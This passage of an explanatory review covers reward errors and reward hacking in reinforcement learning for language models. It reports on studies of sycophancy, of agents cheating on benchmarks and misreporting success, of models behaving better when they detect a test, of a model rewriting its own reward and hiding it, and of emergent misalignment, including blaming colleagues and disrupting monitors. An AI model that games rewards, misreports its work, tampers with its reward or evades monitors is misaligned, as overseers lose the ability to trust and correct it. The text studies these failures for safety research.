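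*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes the clipping explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi, its analysis finds the bias too small to carry a learning signal, and its experiments show gains in models outside the Qwen family. It also notes that Qwen's mathematics models are highly sensitive to prompt format, so part of a measured gain may come from a low starting score.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), researchers gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. On a new set of problems it couldn't have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Shao and colleagues' results fit this explanation, because rewards other than correct ones changed the score by between −0.4 and 4.5 points on problems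 written after the model's training data. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also concludes that these rewards activate memorised answers.

The explanations are compatible, since clipping could amplify either a memorised solution or a habit of writing code. In all of them, the gains come from something the model had learned earlier. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) supports this with checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training. Checkpoints from early in pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from ordinary text, barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Correct rewards helped checkpoints from later in pre-training, but random ones still had little effect. Random rewards led to high accuracy only in some runs, all of them with checkpoints from mid-training, a separate stage that follows pre-training. In the 2026 revision of their paper,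 Shao and colleagues warn that gains from random rewards need not reflect an improvement in ability.

### Answer keys that repeat the model's own mistakes

The gain from wrong answers had a simpler flaw, which was that some of the answers were right. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 20 of Shao and colleagues' "wrong" labels and found that eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking software had failed to recognise the same answer in a different notation. Zhu and Kang then checked the labels more fully with other language models, backed by manual inspection, and removed 16.4% of them.

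They then trained the same model on the 12,769 problems whose labels were truly wrong. On MATH-500, its accuracy ended 9.0 points below that of a model trained on correct labels, compared with a gap of only 5 points in Shao and colleagues' experiment. On two sets of contest problems, it ended 8.5 to 10.0 points below. The loss grew steadily with the share of wrong labels, from an average of 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%.

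Zhu and Kang say these results invalidate the earlier findings of robustness. They do invalidate the claim that wrong labels are nearly as good as correct ones. But the model trained on wrong labels still did better than the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem, and about as well as a model rewarded only for its format. This fits Shao and colleagues' view that much of the improvement doesn't depend on the labels. With several attempts per problem, the model trained on wrong labels solved fewer problems than the untrained model.

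The wrong labels in these experiments were the model's own frequent mistakes, so it matched them easily. Its average reward in training was 149% higher than with correct labels. Its outputs were also less varied, with 9% lower entropy, and its answers were 5 to 24% shorter. Zhu and Kang call this a confirmation bias loop, in which the model is rewarded for mistakes it already tends to make and stops exploring alternatives. Under the replicator equation, at 0.04 per update, a wrong answer that starts at 40% reaches 90% in 65 updates, while one that starts at 1% takes 170.

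When Zhu and Kang used random whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 as the answers, accuracy fell 6.7 to 27.8 points below that of the untrained model, which was worse than training on plausible mistakes. They don't explain why. Most of the random labels probably matched none of the model's answers and had no effect, but nearly every match would have rewarded a wrong answer, and GRPO gives rare successes large advantages.

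Human errors had a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked a sample of 600 exercises from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and corrected the 62% that contained mistakes. Models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7 to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original sample than on the corrected one.

Models seem to differ in how much of this noise they tolerate. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) also replaced correct labels with the model's most common wrong answer. In most settings, training with up to 30% wrong labels gave results close to those with clean labels. Qwen models tolerated up to 70% on mathematics and science but deteriorated at 50% on graph problems. Llama models deteriorated at 50% more generally. Part of the disagreement with Zhu and Kang may come from how tolerance is defined, since a loss of one or two points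 can be described as either robustness or damage.

Random flips do less harm than these labels because, as in supervised learning, errors without a pattern largely cancel.

### When a reward error harms, does nothing or helps

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which errors matter by following the model's score for each output. In the simplest case, where outputs don't influence each other, the score of output y changes at the rate

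π(y)·(r(y) − average reward)

where π(y) is the output's current probability and r(y) its reward.

Suppose a model gives the best possible answer 1% of the time, a mediocre answer 10% of the time and bad answers the rest of the time. The correct rewards are 1, 0.8 and −1, so the average is −0.80. The best answer's score rises at a rate of 0.01 × 1.80 = 0.018, and the mediocre answer's at 0.10 × 1.60 = 0.16, about nine times as fast. The model soon gives the mediocre answer nearly every time. The best answer is then even rarer than at the start, and because the average reward is now close to 0.8, its advantage over the average has shrunk to 0.2. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay in learning the best answer can be arbitrarily long if the answer is rare enough at the start.

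If the checker wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, that answer's score falls slightly and the best answer's score rises at 0.0198. This error helps because the model moves directly towards the best answer. An error usually does nothing if the wrong reward is still below the average, unless it affects the best answer. Errors on very unlikely outputs also have a negligible effect, but the proof covers only a fixed length of training, and with enough updates a rare behaviour can still take over. An error does harm if it gives a bad answer the highest reward. A middling reward for a bad answer can also do harm if the model gives that answer more often than the best one, because training may stall at the bad one.

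The proofs assume a single question and exact gradients, but the same thing can happen in a real model. Shang and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model to meet pairs of requirements, one of which might be to start its response with a verb. One version of the reward gave half a point for each requirement, and the other gave nothing unless the model met both. When one requirement was much easier to meet at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the stricter reward could teach it both. There were exceptions, including cases where only partial credit worked.

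GRPO adds to the problem because it compares each answer only with others in its group. If one program passes 30% of its tests and the other three pass 10%, the first gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as if it had passed every test. To avoid this, *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares answers with a fixed standard of correctness whenever the group's average is below that standard. Models trained this way on coding did better at mathematics than models trained with GRPO, and those trained this way on mathematics did better at coding.

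### False positives and false negatives

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers (false negatives). Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected answers, of which 38.5% were right but differed from the answer key in language, format or notation. When a language model does the checking, accepting wrong answers (false positives) is usually more common. On MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Program tests also tend to accept faulty programs, because they cover only some of the ways a program can fail.

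False negatives slow learning and can lower the final score. In one study, correcting them raised accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%. False positives do more damage at the same value of J. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, the model reached 20.8% with clean rewards. With J at 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives.

One possible reason is that, in their formula, the average advantage of right answers over wrong ones is J divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. On a hard problem, where nearly all answers are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.30 if the checker's false positive rate is 10% and 0.49 if it is 60%. If J is 0.3 in both cases, right answers lead by 1.0 at the lower rate and only 0.6 at the higher one.

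The rates don't measure whether the mistakes follow a pattern the model can learn. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) tested this on arithmetic with checkers that accepted any answer containing a certain word. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the model was trained with a correct checker. When it was "Certainly" at the start of an answer, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A word that worked only half the time had no such effect, because its advantage was too small. Gupta and Joshi report that the damage depended on the word's advantage multiplied by how often the model used it at the start, as in Shang and colleagues' formula. Neither the error rate nor J would have predicted these differences.

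Some false positives are harmless even though they follow a pattern. Weak tests in a set of Python exercises raised the training reward by 8.4 points but left accuracy on other problems almost unchanged, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. The model apparently found no general way to exploit the tests, as models do in reward hacking.

### Corrections and what they achieve

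If the errors are random and their rates are known, developers can correct the rewards so that they are right on average. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, wrong answers receive an average reward of 0.1 and right answers 0.8. Subtracting 0.1 from every reward and dividing by J, the difference between those averages (0.7), restores the averages to 0 and 1. When J is small, however, the division magnifies the random variation in the rewards. Another correction needs only the false negative rate, which developers can estimate by having a small language model recheck about 10% of the rejected answers.

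In a test with artificial false negatives that depended on the answer's format, this second method scored 31.2, against 20.4 without correction. With a real rule-based checker, the gain was only 1.2 to 2.8 points. Zhu and Kang gave the method the true error rates and tested it on a set of labels, half of which were the model's own mistakes. Neither it nor four other modifications of GRPO brought a consistent improvement, and all five stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below ordinary GRPO with clean labels.

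Better checking also helps, but the gains are modest. TinyV uses a small language model to recheck answers that a rule-based checker rejects. This raised the trained model's score by 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. Another checker was far more accurate than the standard software when tested on its own, but using it for rewards raised the model's score by only 0.8 points.

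In the experiments on learnable false positives, using a perfect checker every tenth step turned a permanent plateau into a delay. Preventing collapse required a perfect check every second step, and even then the model kept using the rewarded word. For wrong answer keys, the only remedy that Gupta and Joshi found to work was checking the labels again.

### How correct rewards can entrench a policy

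Reinforcement can also narrow what a model does even when every reward is correct. Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time, by geometry 20% of the time, and gets it wrong the rest of the time. Both methods earn the same reward and the same advantage, but the plain softmax gradient multiplies the advantage by each method's probability, so the score for algebra rises twice as fast. In Rad and colleagues' model of GRPO, the correct answer that was most likely at the start eventually displaces all the others.

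*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* argues that this leads to a sudden loss of accuracy late in training. It defines a strategy as a group of outputs that updates tend to strengthen or weaken together, which in practice is roughly a method of solution. Under assumptions about learning rates and answer length, the paper proves that GRPO and two of its variants will probably concentrate almost all the probability for a question on one strategy. A second theorem shows that a model needs a minimum number of usable strategies to remain accurate across varied questions, so its accuracy collapses when training leaves it with fewer.

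To detect this early, the researchers compute for each answer a vector v, the direction in which the model's output scores would have to change to make that answer more likely. For a group of answers, they then calculate

MEI = |Σv|² / Σ|v|²

The ratio, called the Mirrored Entanglement Index, is about 1 if the vectors are unrelated and equals the number of answers in the group if they are all identical. In a GRPO run, the index passed the warning level of 1.013 early in training, well before accuracy fell.

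A fixed penalty for moving away from the starting model doesn't reliably prevent the collapse, because a large enough difference in reward outweighs it. The researchers' remedy, Mesh Learning, suggests four methods for each training question and penalises the model if some methods gain probability faster than others. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 56.7% on the 2026 AIME with Mesh Learning, compared with 43.3% with the best existing alternative. Suggesting the methods without the penalty brought little or no improvement. Concentration doesn't always cause a collapse. The second theorem requires varied answers, so it doesn't apply to multiple-choice questions, which reuse the same four options.

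A policy can also prevent a learner from acquiring the skill it needs to earn more reward from a better policy. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows this with an agent that chooses between two branches, S and E, and then has to reproduce the values of two signals. There are three signals, but the agent's network can keep only two of them fully separate. Signals 1 and 2 never occur together on S, so an agent that always chooses S loses nothing by storing them in the same place. On E they often occur together, and the agent confuses them.

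Before any penalty for errors, S pays 0 and E pays 0.5. With a network fitted to S, confusion costs an average of 1 on E, so E earns −0.5 and the agent is right to avoid it. If it practised E, the network would store the signals differently and earn the full 0.5. But the less often the agent chooses E, the less its errors there count in training. The probability p of choosing E follows the replicator equation again:

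change in p = p(1 − p)·(0.5 − D)

D is the extra penalty for errors on E. D is 1 when p is below 38% and −1 when p is above 62%. An agent that starts with p below about 44% ends up always choosing S, and one that starts above that ends up always choosing E. The rewards are correct, and the agent fits its own data correctly.

The same thing happened with trained neural networks. Only 4 of 100 agents that initially preferred S ended up choosing E most of the time, compared with all 100 that initially preferred E. When the networks had enough capacity to keep the signals apart, every agent ended up favouring E.

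Shi and colleagues prove that an agent can escape the trap if its training data keep enough examples of the better action, even when it currently avoids that action. In a longer version of the task, temporarily starting agents at later stages they seldom reached on their own improved the final result in all 20 comparisons. In Crafter, a survival game, giving extra weight to rare experiences raised an agent's average training score from 7.83 to 8.43, though this improvement may have had causes other than escaping such a trap.

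## Imperfect rewards under strong optimisation

No answer key can show whether a chatbot's reply is helpful, so designers use a proxy reward, something measurable that usually goes along with what they want. A common choice is the score of a reward model, a second network trained to predict which of two replies a person would prefer. A reward model gives the same odd reply the same undeservedly high score every time, so its mistakes don't cancel out as a checker's random errors do, and training can find that reply and reinforce it. This is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

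### Why the search finds the mistakes

Suppose a reward model scores 999 replies in 1,000 correctly but gives the remaining one, a bad reply, the highest score of all. A single reply will be the bad one 0.1% of the time. In best-of-n selection, the policy writes n replies and the developer keeps the one with the highest score, so the bad reply is kept whenever it appears. That happens 9.5% of the time with 100 replies, 63% with 1,000 and 99% with 5,000. The reward model's average accuracy hasn't changed, but the outcome now depends on its highest scores, where the mistake is. Reinforcement learning also favours the bad reply, because each update makes replies with above-average scores more likely.

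Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, start with a mild case, in which the proxy score is the true quality X plus an independent random error Z. If both follow a bell curve around zero, a reply with proxy score s has an expected true quality of

s·Var(X)/(Var(X) + Var(Z))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, half of every gain in the proxy is real, and a reply that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. The result is disappointing, but more optimisation still helps.

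The true reward falls only if something else also goes wrong. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to replies unlike any in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, the reward model may give higher scores to any longer answer, and the policy will learn to write answers far longer than those the reward model judged correctly. This is also distribution shift, but here the optimisation causes it.

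### The fitted laws

Measuring the effect requires knowing the true reward, and human ratings are expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard instead of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from most of those labels. The team then optimised a policy against each proxy and tracked the policy's gold score.

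They measured the amount of optimisation by how far the policy had moved from its starting point. The usual measure is the KL divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the replies y that the new policy writes, where π(y) is a reply's new probability and π₀(y) its old one. Their d is the square root of this number. For best-of-n selection the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so d is about 1.4 for 16 replies and 2.4 for 1,000. (All logarithms here are natural.) The gain in true reward followed two formulas:

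Best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constant α describes the early gain and β how quickly further optimisation eats into it. Both have to be fitted separately for each method. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the first formula gives:

| Distance d | Gain in true reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 |
| 2.5 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 2.5 |
| 7.5 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0 |
| 12 | −2.4 |

The gain peaks at d = 5, where the slope, α − 2βd, is zero. It falls back to zero at d = 10, and beyond that the policy is worse than it was at the start. Meanwhile, the proxy score generally keeps rising. These constants are chosen for easy arithmetic and are unrealistic, since reaching d = 5 would mean choosing the best of about 200 billion replies. In the actual experiments, the gold score rose and fell within the range the researchers could test. For reinforcement learning with α = 1 and β = 0.5, the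 gain would peak at about d = 2.7 and disappear at about d = 7.4.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 replies, and it then held for up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their scores stayed reliable under more optimisation. More training data also helped, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. Larger policies gained less from optimisation but reached their peak at almost the same distance.

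Later work supports the rise and fall in quality more firmly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) examines methods that train a policy on human preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4 judged quality, Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but so did a quadratic in d, the form they had found for best-of-n. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the original experiments varied the amount of preference data but did not produce an explicit law for its effect.

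*Defining and characterizing reward gaming* proves a general theorem about when a proxy is safe to optimise without limit. It calls two rewards unhackable if raising one can never lower the other. When a policy can mix its actions in any proportions, two rewards are unhackable only if one is constant or both rank all policies identically. Other unhackable pairs exist if the choice is limited to a finite set of policies. The theorem doesn't predict how much damage a given proxy will do, or how soon.

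Gao and colleagues' laws don't cover the gap between what raters choose and what people want, because the gold standard in their experiments was a model. The laws also don't cover deliberate manipulation of a reward, because the policies were too weak to do it. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for systems that can, which now include agents able to edit the tests that grade them.

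### A boat race and a chatbot update

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known early case, an agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. The researchers assumed that a high score would go with racing well. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

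Google DeepMind (2020) described the points in CoastRunners as a shaping reward, which is given for intermediate steps and is meant to make the goal easier to learn. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", which means roughly that the agent loses the reward again when it goes back, so a full circle earns nothing. The CoastRunners agent kept its points, so circling was the best policy for the reward it had.

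An overly agreeable chatbot is harder to recognise as a failure than a burning boat in a race, because users may like it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

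Reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combined several reward signals with different weights, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so the signal was informative on average, but users sometimes prefer agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the update's changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the primary reward signal that was holding sycophancy in check. The company published no experiment separating the effect of the ratings from the effects of other changes, such as those to the model's memory of past conversations.

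The checks before release had mostly looked good. In a trial with a small number of users, people seemed to like the new model. But the measures in such trials included the same thumbs ratings that the update had brought into training, so a model that had learned to win approval would score well on them. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks, and it released the update because of the user data, a decision it later called wrong. It has since made behaviour problems of this kind grounds for blocking a release.

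Sycophancy persists. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes figures Anthropic published in 2026 on conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations. The rate was higher in those about relationships (25%) and spirituality (38%).

### Exploits that the usual score doesn't reveal

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested whether developers would notice such problems from a model's ordinary performance. The researchers built four environments, each with a different loophole, and used reinforcement learning to train language models in them. The models often found the loopholes without being told to exploit them. Some learned to behave safely only in situations that looked like tests, or to claim that their answers were correct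 when they were not. Others copied text to score higher on an automatic measure, or changed a score left exposed in the environment.

In some cases, normal task performance held steady or even improved while the exploit became more common. In Gao and colleagues' curves, by contrast, the gold score eventually drops, so anyone who can measure it can see that something is wrong. An exploit can raise the reward without reducing the model's skill at the task, and a test of skill then won't detect it. The researchers recommend inspecting the environments, the reward and the scoring channels. They built the loopholes deliberately, so their results don't show how many ordinary training environments contain one.

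### When breaking a rule pays

Developers can add a penalty for breaking rules, but they can apply it only to the violations they detect. Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it violating a safety rule. Breaking the rule pays on average if

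G > q·F

where G is the extra reward from the violation, q the chance of detection and F the penalty. With G = 1 and F = 10, the violation pays whenever q is below 10%. If the monitor catches 20% of violations, each one loses the agent 1 point on average, and training makes violations rarer. If it catches 5%, each gains 0.5, and training makes them more common.

A heavier penalty lowers the threshold, but it doesn't deter a type of violation that the monitor never catches. The chance of detection can also fall during training, since whatever makes detection less likely earns more reward. Baum therefore argues that more training can make an agent less safe, and that better monitors help but don't remove the incentive. He adds that an agent able to tell safety training from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only during safety training. This analysis of incentives shows which behaviour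 the reward favours, but whether a particular model learns that behaviour also depends on whether it ever tries it.

### How often current models cheat

In December 2026, news reports such as Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026) suggested that reward hacking had become rare in some of the newest models. The study behind them is the reward hacking test in Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company. Gray Swan gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted the runs in which the agent cheated. In one, the agent had to free up space in a shared store of files, and it deleted a large file that another team was still using. These are some of the results, including several from InternetUA's report on the test (2026):

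| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The newest models from two companies rarely cheat on this test, while others cheat in half the runs or more. But the rates depend heavily on the test. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 tied in Gray Swan's results, but on a different benchmark, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found cheating in about 10% of runs by Fable 5.2 and 30% by Opus 5.5.

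Peralice also found a reason to doubt low rates of cheating. In one environment designed to tempt models, Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of runs. The rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line identifying the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1 (57% against 53%). If a model cheats less when it detects that it is being tested, tests will understate how much it cheats elsewhere. Peralice describes these findings, which took a couple of days' work, as very tentative.

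Earlier tests in 2026 gave higher figures. The UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Most didn't admit it when asked. One of them, GPT-5.4, had a cheating rate of 14.1%, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Instructions also matter. In Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026), 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that any work that passed the visible tests would be accepted.

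Figures from real use are scarcer. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found that the agent severely misrepresented its success in about 2% of them. In one session, an agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert and then reported the conversion as complete. At that rate, someone who runs 50 sessions a week would see about one case of severe misrepresentation a week.

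All of these numbers depend on detecting cheating. When the evaluation group METR looked for reward hacking by OpenAI's o3, it first picked out runs with suspiciously high scores, then read every run on the affected tasks. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that the second step found far more cases, because many attempts at cheating had failed. METR's detection methods also flagged many innocent runs. Efroni's *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) avoids part of this difficulty by planting known loopholes in tasks, so that a program can reliably detect when an agent uses one, but this method does not measure the use of other loopholes.

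### Penalties, graders and repaired tasks

The standard protection against overoptimisation is a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the policy moves away from its starting point. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it worked like early stopping. At any given distance, policies trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than those trained without it, but no higher gold score. So the penalty can keep a policy from going far past the point where the gold score peaks, but it doesn't raise the peak, and choosing its strength requires some idea of where the peak is. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. They also note that a small, well-aimed change can greatly alter a policy's behaviour while adding little KL divergence.

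Better graders do raise the peak. Besides using larger reward models, developers can collect fresh human ratings as the policy changes and train a new reward model on them. If k rounds of this split the distance d evenly, Gao and colleagues' formula predicts an extra gain of

β·d·log k

In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single round had lost all its gain by d = 7.4. Four rounds covering the same total distance would end with a gain of about 5.1. This prediction depends on α and β staying the same in every round and on the distances adding up, which Gao and colleagues did not test. Fresh ratings also can't correct a preference that the raters hold, such as a liking for flattery. Correcting for a known bias may not be enough either. In the 2024 study of training without a reward model, an adjustment for answer length did not prevent overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

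In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI attributes progress in its recent models to improvements ranging from the pre-training data to the grading in reinforcement learning. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Because so much changed at once, this figure can't show how much the grading contributed. OpenAI also acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what such results reveal.

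Designers can also change the task so that the exploit no longer earns a high reward, for example by rewarding the boat for progress along the course. This is probably the most reliable way to close a known loophole, but someone has to find the loophole first, and it may not show up in the ordinary score.

When a task has no honest solution, cheating may be the only way to earn a reward. *Fixed or just hidden?* (2026) models this case and finds that penalising detected cheating favours concealed cheating over open cheating whenever the penalty avoided outweighs the effort of concealment. Its alternatives are to withdraw the reward for cheating and to reward an honest report that the task can't be solved. But if cheating takes little effort and is hard to detect, the reward for such a report has to be almost as large as the reward for a solution. An agent may then earn the most by reporting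 that a solvable task is impossible, so developers would have to check the reports too.

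## From rewarded cheating to wider misbehaviour

In the cases described so far, training rewarded the cheating itself. Such training might also produce misbehaviour that no grader rewarded. A model that has learned to fake its test results could go on to lie about them, or break into another computer to find the answers. Some experiments have produced such behaviour, but others with similar methods have produced little of it.

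### What else an update strengthens

A training update makes the rewarded output more likely by changing parameters that the model also uses for other tasks. Suppose a model works out what its grader checks, then writes a program that passes the checks without doing the job. The reward strengthens both the trick and the reasoning that led to it, and the model can use that reasoning in tasks unrelated to programming. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* discusses the hypothesis that training reinforces a model's motivations along with its outputs. "Motivations" here means general internal features that steer what the model writes, not felt desires.

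A habit can spread this way even if it didn't help earn the reward. Suppose a model writes 100 answers, and in 20 of them it first considers what the grader will reward. Of those 20 answers, 15 earn a reward of 1, as do 35 of the other 80, and the rest earn 0. The average reward is then 0.75 with the habit and 0.44 without it. Under the replicator equation with a learning rate of 0.04, the habit would grow from 20% of answers to 50% in about 110 updates if that difference stayed the same. This would happen whether thinking about the grader improved the answers or merely tended to occur in answers that were good for other reasons.

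A model is *reward-seeking* if it generally does whatever it believes its grader will reward, regardless of what users or developers want. This differs from reward hacking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can hack out of narrow habit, for example by always marking difficult tests to be skipped, without reasoning about rewards. A reward-seeker can behave well as long as it believes good behaviour earns the reward, so it may do well on safety tests and still behave badly when it thinks the grader wants something else, or that nobody is grading.

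### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

A model doesn't have to think about rewards to earn them. It could simply learn what works in each training environment. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to ask when reward-seeking would win anyway. In each environment, the expected reward is

p·S + (1 − p)·L

where p is the probability that the model reasons about the reward, S is its average reward when it does, and L is its average reward when it doesn't. Training raises p while S is greater than L. But L also improves with practice, and once the model has learned the environment well, reasoning about the reward may no longer give it an advantage.

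The number of environments matters because reasoning about graders is useful in all of them, while much of what a model learns about one environment is useless in the next. Suppose reward-seeking starts at one answer in a million, and each of the first 200 updates in an environment adds 0.04 to its log-odds. After that, the model has learned the skills specific to that environment, and reward-seeking no longer has an advantage. With 10,000 updates in a single environment, the log-odds rise by 8 and reward-seeking levels off at about 0.3% of answers. If developers split the 10,000 updates between two environments, and reward-seeking carries over completely but the specific skills don't, the log-odds rise by 16 and reward-seeking reaches 90%.

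In this example, a habit a thousand times rarer would need only one more environment. In the *Physics of RL* simulations, the number of environments needed rises faster, roughly as a power of the habit's rarity. The toy model also relies on strong assumptions. It sorts every answer into reward-seeking or not, and in the cases that favour reward-seeking, the habit starts with an advantage and carries over to new environments at least as well as other skills.

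*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops the idea into a more formal framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and similar behaviour, wrote the paper with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The framework quantifies the training pressures that raise or lower the rate at which a model shows a trait. The aim is to identify which pressure makes a harmful trait more common, so that developers can change that part of the training. The researchers checked the framework on several reinforcement learning set-ups and models. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

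This complicates the remedy for goal misgeneralisation. Varying the levels worked in the coin game because it separated "get the coin" from "go right". If every new environment comes with a grader, adding environments doesn't separate "do the task" from "satisfy the grader". Developers would need situations in which doing the task and satisfying the grader require different behaviour, and they would need to reward doing the task.

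### From flattery to reward tampering

Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) was an early experiment on whether small faults lead to larger ones. The researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that gave it opportunities for increasingly serious cheating. In the first, the model could earn reward by echoing the user's political views. In a later one, it could alter a checklist so that unfinished work looked complete. Finally, they gave the model access to a copy of its own code, including the part that set its reward, a situation in which they never trained it.

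The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also tried to hide the change. A model trained only to be helpful never attempted this in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance.

When the researchers trained the model to stop flattering, it tampered much less often, which suggests that the flattery had contributed to the tampering. But it still tampered more often than the model that had never been trained on these tasks. Adding standard training for harmlessness made no significant difference.

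The set-up made tampering easier than it would normally be. The researchers told the model that it was in training, gave it a private space for planning, and deliberately rewarded dishonesty in the earlier tasks. Anthropic drew no conclusion about how often models of the time would tamper in realistic conditions.

### Emergent misalignment

Supervised training on a narrow fault can make a model misbehave more broadly. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that recommended AI rule over humans. The original model gave no such answers. They called this effect *emergent misalignment*.

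The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests, so that the user asked for it for a computer security class. A model trained on these examples didn't become broadly misaligned. The effect therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which was helping the user in the class examples but slipping flaws into a stranger's program in the original ones.

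Later in 2025, Anthropic reported a similar effect from reinforcement learning. Models that had learned to hack the rewards in its coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outside researchers couldn't examine those environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained two Olmo models and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three known loopholes.

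In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the instructions and asked the models not to use them. All four models still learned to use them in most runs. In another version, they first trained the models on about 70,000 artificial documents describing the loopholes, then gave no hints during reinforcement learning. Both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

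The researchers then measured how often each model misbehaved on six tests unrelated to the programming problems. These are the results for the four Olmo runs in the second version:

| Run | Average over six tests | Blaming a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

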